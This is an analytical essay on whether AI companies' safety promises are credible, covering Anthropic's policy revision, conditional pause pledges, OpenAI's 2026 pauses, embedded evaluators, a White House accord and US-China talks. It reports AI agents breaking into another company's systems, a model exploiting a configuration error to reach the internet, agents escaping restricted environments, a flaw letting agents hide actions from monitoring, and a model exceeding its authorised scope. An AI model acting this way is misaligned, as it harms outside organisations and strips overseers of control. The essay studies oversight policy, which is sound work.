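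In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless. Their case is understandable because Anthropic could have foreseen in 2023 that competition would make a pause expensive, and rivals can't rely much on a promise that lapses when competition increases.

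In Anthropic's defense, it withdrew the promise openly instead of quietly breaking it. A company that had never intended to pause could have left the promise in place, enjoyed the credit and avoided the criticism. But this defense is weaker if Anthropic expected the promise to require a pause soon, because withdrawing it would then have avoided a more embarrassing breach. It also weakens as regulators begin to rely on companies' own policies, because a company that the law holds to what it publishes has a reason to promise less. GovAI notes that frameworks like Anthropic's have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

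One withdrawn promise should lower trust in AI companies' promises, but not eliminate it. Suppose an outsider starts out thinking that every possible rate at which AI companies keep promises that require sacrifice is equally likely. The chance that a company will keep the next such promise is then 1/2. By Laplace's rule of succession, a standard result in probability, one broken promise lowers this to 1/3, and a second lowers it to 1/4. Kept promises that required little sacrifice should not count, however many there are.

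The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and July 2026. Frequent revision is reasonable when the technology changes every month, but it prevents rivals from planning around any one clause. A company could reassure rivals more by agreeing that any weakening of its policy would take effect only after, say, a year. Rivals would then have time to respond, and any new leaders of the company would be bound by the old promise during the delay.

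### Promising to pause if others do

A developer that drops an unconditional pledge can still commit to restraint by promising to pause if its rivals pause too. This addresses its fear of being exploited, because if it holds back only when its rival does, it never receives the −1 payoff for holding back alone.

Suppose A and B both sign such a pledge, and each would find out about a breach at once. If B is benign, it gets 2 by signing and 0 if both race. If B is hostile, it has no chance to exploit A under an enforced pledge, so it gets 1 by signing and 0 if both race. Both types sign, so A can hold back without knowing B's intentions, as with the contract that fined a developer for racing. Bova and colleagues suggested a similar condition for the windfall clause.

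If each company promises to pause once the others have paused, they can all keep their promises without anyone pausing. They avoid this if each instead promises to pause on a fixed date, provided that all the others have signed by then.

Each additional company also makes the condition harder to meet. If each of four rivals is 90% likely to sign, the chance that all four do is 66%. With nine rivals it is 39%. Companies could require signatures only from the rivals with most of the computing power, but they would then have to accept some risk from the rest.

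A conditional pledge can also be empty. Suppose a leading company is confident of winning and would lose 20 units if everybody paused, but gains 2 by looking cooperative. It will sign if it thinks the chance of a joint pause is below 10%. A company that says it would gladly pause if China did, while expecting China to refuse, gives very little evidence of good intentions. It would give more by helping to bring about the condition, for example by helping to develop the verification a joint pause would need.

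Anthropic's condition is different because it depends on the company's own lead. This has some logic, since in *Racing to the Precipice* a leader that wants to stay ahead can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. But close races are also the most dangerous, so the exception applies when restraint by everyone would do the most good. Anthropic would also have to judge how far ahead it was, and its estimate might well depend on whether it wanted to continue.

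### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped some training in 2026 after a series of accidents, without waiting for rivals to do the same. In July, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused training of its most advanced models and shifted resources towards safety. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training again.

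OpenAI used its 11-day pause in September to have teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it had fixed. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's finding that agents had been able to "move between systems, and reach the live internet". METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, separately reported weaknesses they had found earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the nonprofits it had repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

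A developer that cared only about profit would probably have paused too. Agents that break into other companies' computers can bring lawsuits and drive away customers, and a company has to fix its own security even if it doesn't care about anyone else's. Suppose A has 60% trust in OpenAI, and thinks that 95% of benign companies and 80% of hostile ones would pause after such an incident. The pause then raises A's trust to 64%.

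Eleven days was also short, about 6% of the six-month pause in the earlier example. In the reassurance game, a first step of that size deters hostile developers from imitating benign ones only if trust is no higher than 3%. If trust is higher, a hostile developer would give up eleven days to be trusted for six months.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October, a delay twice as long as the pause itself. The delay did not affect OpenAI's own security, but a rival that had decided to hold back for as long as OpenAI did could have lost three weeks before learning that the pause was over. Companies that want rivals to reciprocate their pauses would have to announce the end of a pause as promptly as the beginning.

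*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is somewhat better evidence of restraint than the pauses, since a company loses sales by withholding a finished product. But self-interest could also explain the decision, because customers don't want a model that exceeds its instructions and OpenAI already faced close scrutiny. In November, California sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth above safety.

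OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of them might never have discovered it, and each now has grounds for complaint. A company that cared only about its reputation would have been tempted to keep quiet, though it might also have feared the truth would come out later. Outsiders could judge OpenAI's motives much better than they can from the pauses if they knew how many of these organisations would have found out anyway.

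### The promise to let evaluators in

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for slower development of advanced models. It appeared after researchers had left the company and voiced fears about the technology. ANI reported that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman soon promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

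This exchange looks like Osgood's method of small reciprocal steps. Amodei chose a step that was large enough to notice and hard for a rival to exploit, and his main competitor responded with a similar one. Both companies also had an interest in looking responsible while politicians and the public were alarmed.

Whether evaluators reveal anything about a company's intentions depends on what they can see. Suppose admitting them costs any company 1 in time and leaked secrets, and being trusted is worth 4. A benign company has nothing else to lose, so it admits them. A hostile company also loses 10 if they expose it. With full access, they might have a 60% chance of doing so. Admitting them would then cost the hostile company an average of 7, and it would refuse. If narrow access reduces the chance to 10%, the cost is 2, and it admits them too. In this example, evaluators separate the two types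 only if they have at least a 30% chance of exposing a hostile company. (The numbers are invented.)

The companies promised access that would meet such a standard. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, and Altman spoke of "employee-like access". Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

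Anthropic and OpenAI were less generous in the negotiations. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing unnamed sources, reports that both were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. By 8 October Anthropic's position in some talks seemed to have changed. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it sought no approval rights over the full text and only removed confidential information.

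Both companies had an honest reason to be cautious, because an evaluator might later take trade secrets to a competitor. This is the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. A person familiar with the companies' past dealings told Reuters that the information the companies most want to protect can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. A company with something to hide can therefore give the same reasons for refusing access as a company protecting trade secrets.

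OpenAI gave more grounds for suspicion that autumn when it fired three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whatever the reason, other employees may now be more afraid to speak to evaluators, who depend on them to learn where to look.

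Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, to lead the work. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. An evaluator that hopes for further contracts has a reason not to publish bad news, as would an inspector paid by the country under inspection. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

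### What OpenAI's evaluators can see

On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with four organisations. The table draws on the terms of those agreements as quoted and discussed in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Organisation | What it examines | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI approves in advance which employees it can talk to |
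| METR | Misbehaviour by models in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Covers one training run, and less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

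OpenAI let evaluators in about two months after Altman's promise, but not on the terms he had described. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four organisations can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Thezvi adds that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which he considers an evaluator's main job. That omission is serious for a rival, which most needs to know whether the company keeps its rules.

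OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen them over time. Evaluators can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) was unpersuaded, and objected that OpenAI has the final say over much of what evaluators investigate. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

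The arrangement is still a large improvement on what came before. After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI, or 18 working days in total. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Apollo's team of six will be there for four months, or about 500 working days in total. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, and OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow it with about eight weeks of broader work in early 2027.

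*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that Apollo had also secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This helps readers judge its reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how the removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report any refusal to confirm.

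The ability to report removals gives OpenAI a reason to make few of them. Suppose 30% of findings are bad, and readers think a company would remove every bad finding and 10% of the others. When they see that it has removed one, they should put the chance that it was bad at

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 81%.

An honest company that doesn't want readers to assume it removed bad findings will remove as little as it can. If evaluators had to keep removals secret, readers would see only the good findings and could not tell an honest company from one that had hidden the bad ones.

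The pledge therefore produced something that a cautious commercial company would also have accepted. Evaluators could still find evidence that embarrasses OpenAI, and its response would reveal more than the agreements do. Publishing such a finding and delaying a product because of it would be much better evidence of good intentions than any of OpenAI's promises so far.

### From voluntary accord to law

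On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the steps as voluntary and notes that the accord signalled there would be no government regulation for now.

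Signing required little of companies that had already announced similar plans, and all of them stood to benefit if the accord kept regulation away. A hostile company would have signed for that reason alone. But the accord may have had some effect on conduct. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. Altman had already promised such assessments, with more access than OpenAI then gave, so the accord may also have given the company an easier standard to meet.

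A law changes the payoffs more directly than a voluntary promise does. Suppose a company would gain 2 by skipping an audit. A promise won't stop it unless breaking that promise would hurt its reputation by at least as much. If a law requires the audit and regulators catch half of all violations, a fine of 4 cancels the expected gain. The law also assures a careful company that its domestic competitors face the same requirement, so it is less likely to lose ground by obeying. Foreign competitors may escape the law, which is one reason companies and governments keep bringing up China.

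Anthropic has backed AI transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois (SB 315). The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei no longer thinks such measures are enough. He wants qualified outsiders to test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a model, as regulators do with unsafe aircraft. His essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also describes political institutions as very slow.

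A company risks little by asking for regulation that it expects to be rejected. The request can also be self-interested, because a leading company can afford audits that might bankrupt a smaller rival. But the agency Amodei describes, if created, could block Anthropic's products too. A company that planned to release dangerous models would be unwise to ask for such an agency, so the proposal is modest evidence of good intentions. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic kept supporting the proposal once a law was likely to pass.

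Audits required by law would still depend on the quality of the tests. Evaluators told NPR that current methods often can't predict how a model will behave outside the settings they tested. If a test catches only 30% of dangerous models, 70% will still get through even if the law makes every company run it, and the public may trust the results too much.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

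Presidents Trump and Xi also made promises about AI at a summit in Washington in September 2026, where they agreed to hold regular talks on its risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the talks would begin by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry also gave November as the date, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

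On 10 November, Bessent said the talks should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems and that he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported.

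Like the Cold War hotline, an incident channel can be useful even between hostile states. But a government that reports an escaped AI system admits a failure and may reveal how advanced its systems are. If each side reports only incidents that the other would have noticed anyway, the channel will prevent some misunderstandings but create little trust. An early report of an incident that the other side could not have detected would be a real concession.

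Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control and guard against its safety risks, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent then said the presidents had agreed that AI should never take major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Public accounts of the meeting do not mention a formal session of the new dialogue.

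The military agreement is cheap talk for now. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and they still have to decide which actions count as major. Even a sincere government could break the spirit of the agreement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless the two sides clearly define which decisions humans must make. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds would comply with the wording but exercise little control.

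The agreement may nevertheless last, because neither government wants to lose command of its own weapons. Each might keep it even if it expected the other to cheat. A promise like this is believable because keeping it requires little sacrifice, but that also makes it weak evidence of whether either country would give up an advantage.

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the United States tightened its chip restrictions by issuing rules that limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and servers. China objected, and analysts told CNA that the rules could test the improved relations (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026). Chinese officials may take the rules as proof that the United States wants to win, even if American officials see them only as caution towards a competitor.

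By keeping China short of chips, the restrictions might also make a future pause easier to enforce. In Gan's model, a pause never holds if the follower has as much computing power as the leader, because the follower could catch up too quickly after cheating. But the restrictions would give China more reason to fear what the United States would do with its lead, and less reason to agree to a pause that preserved it.
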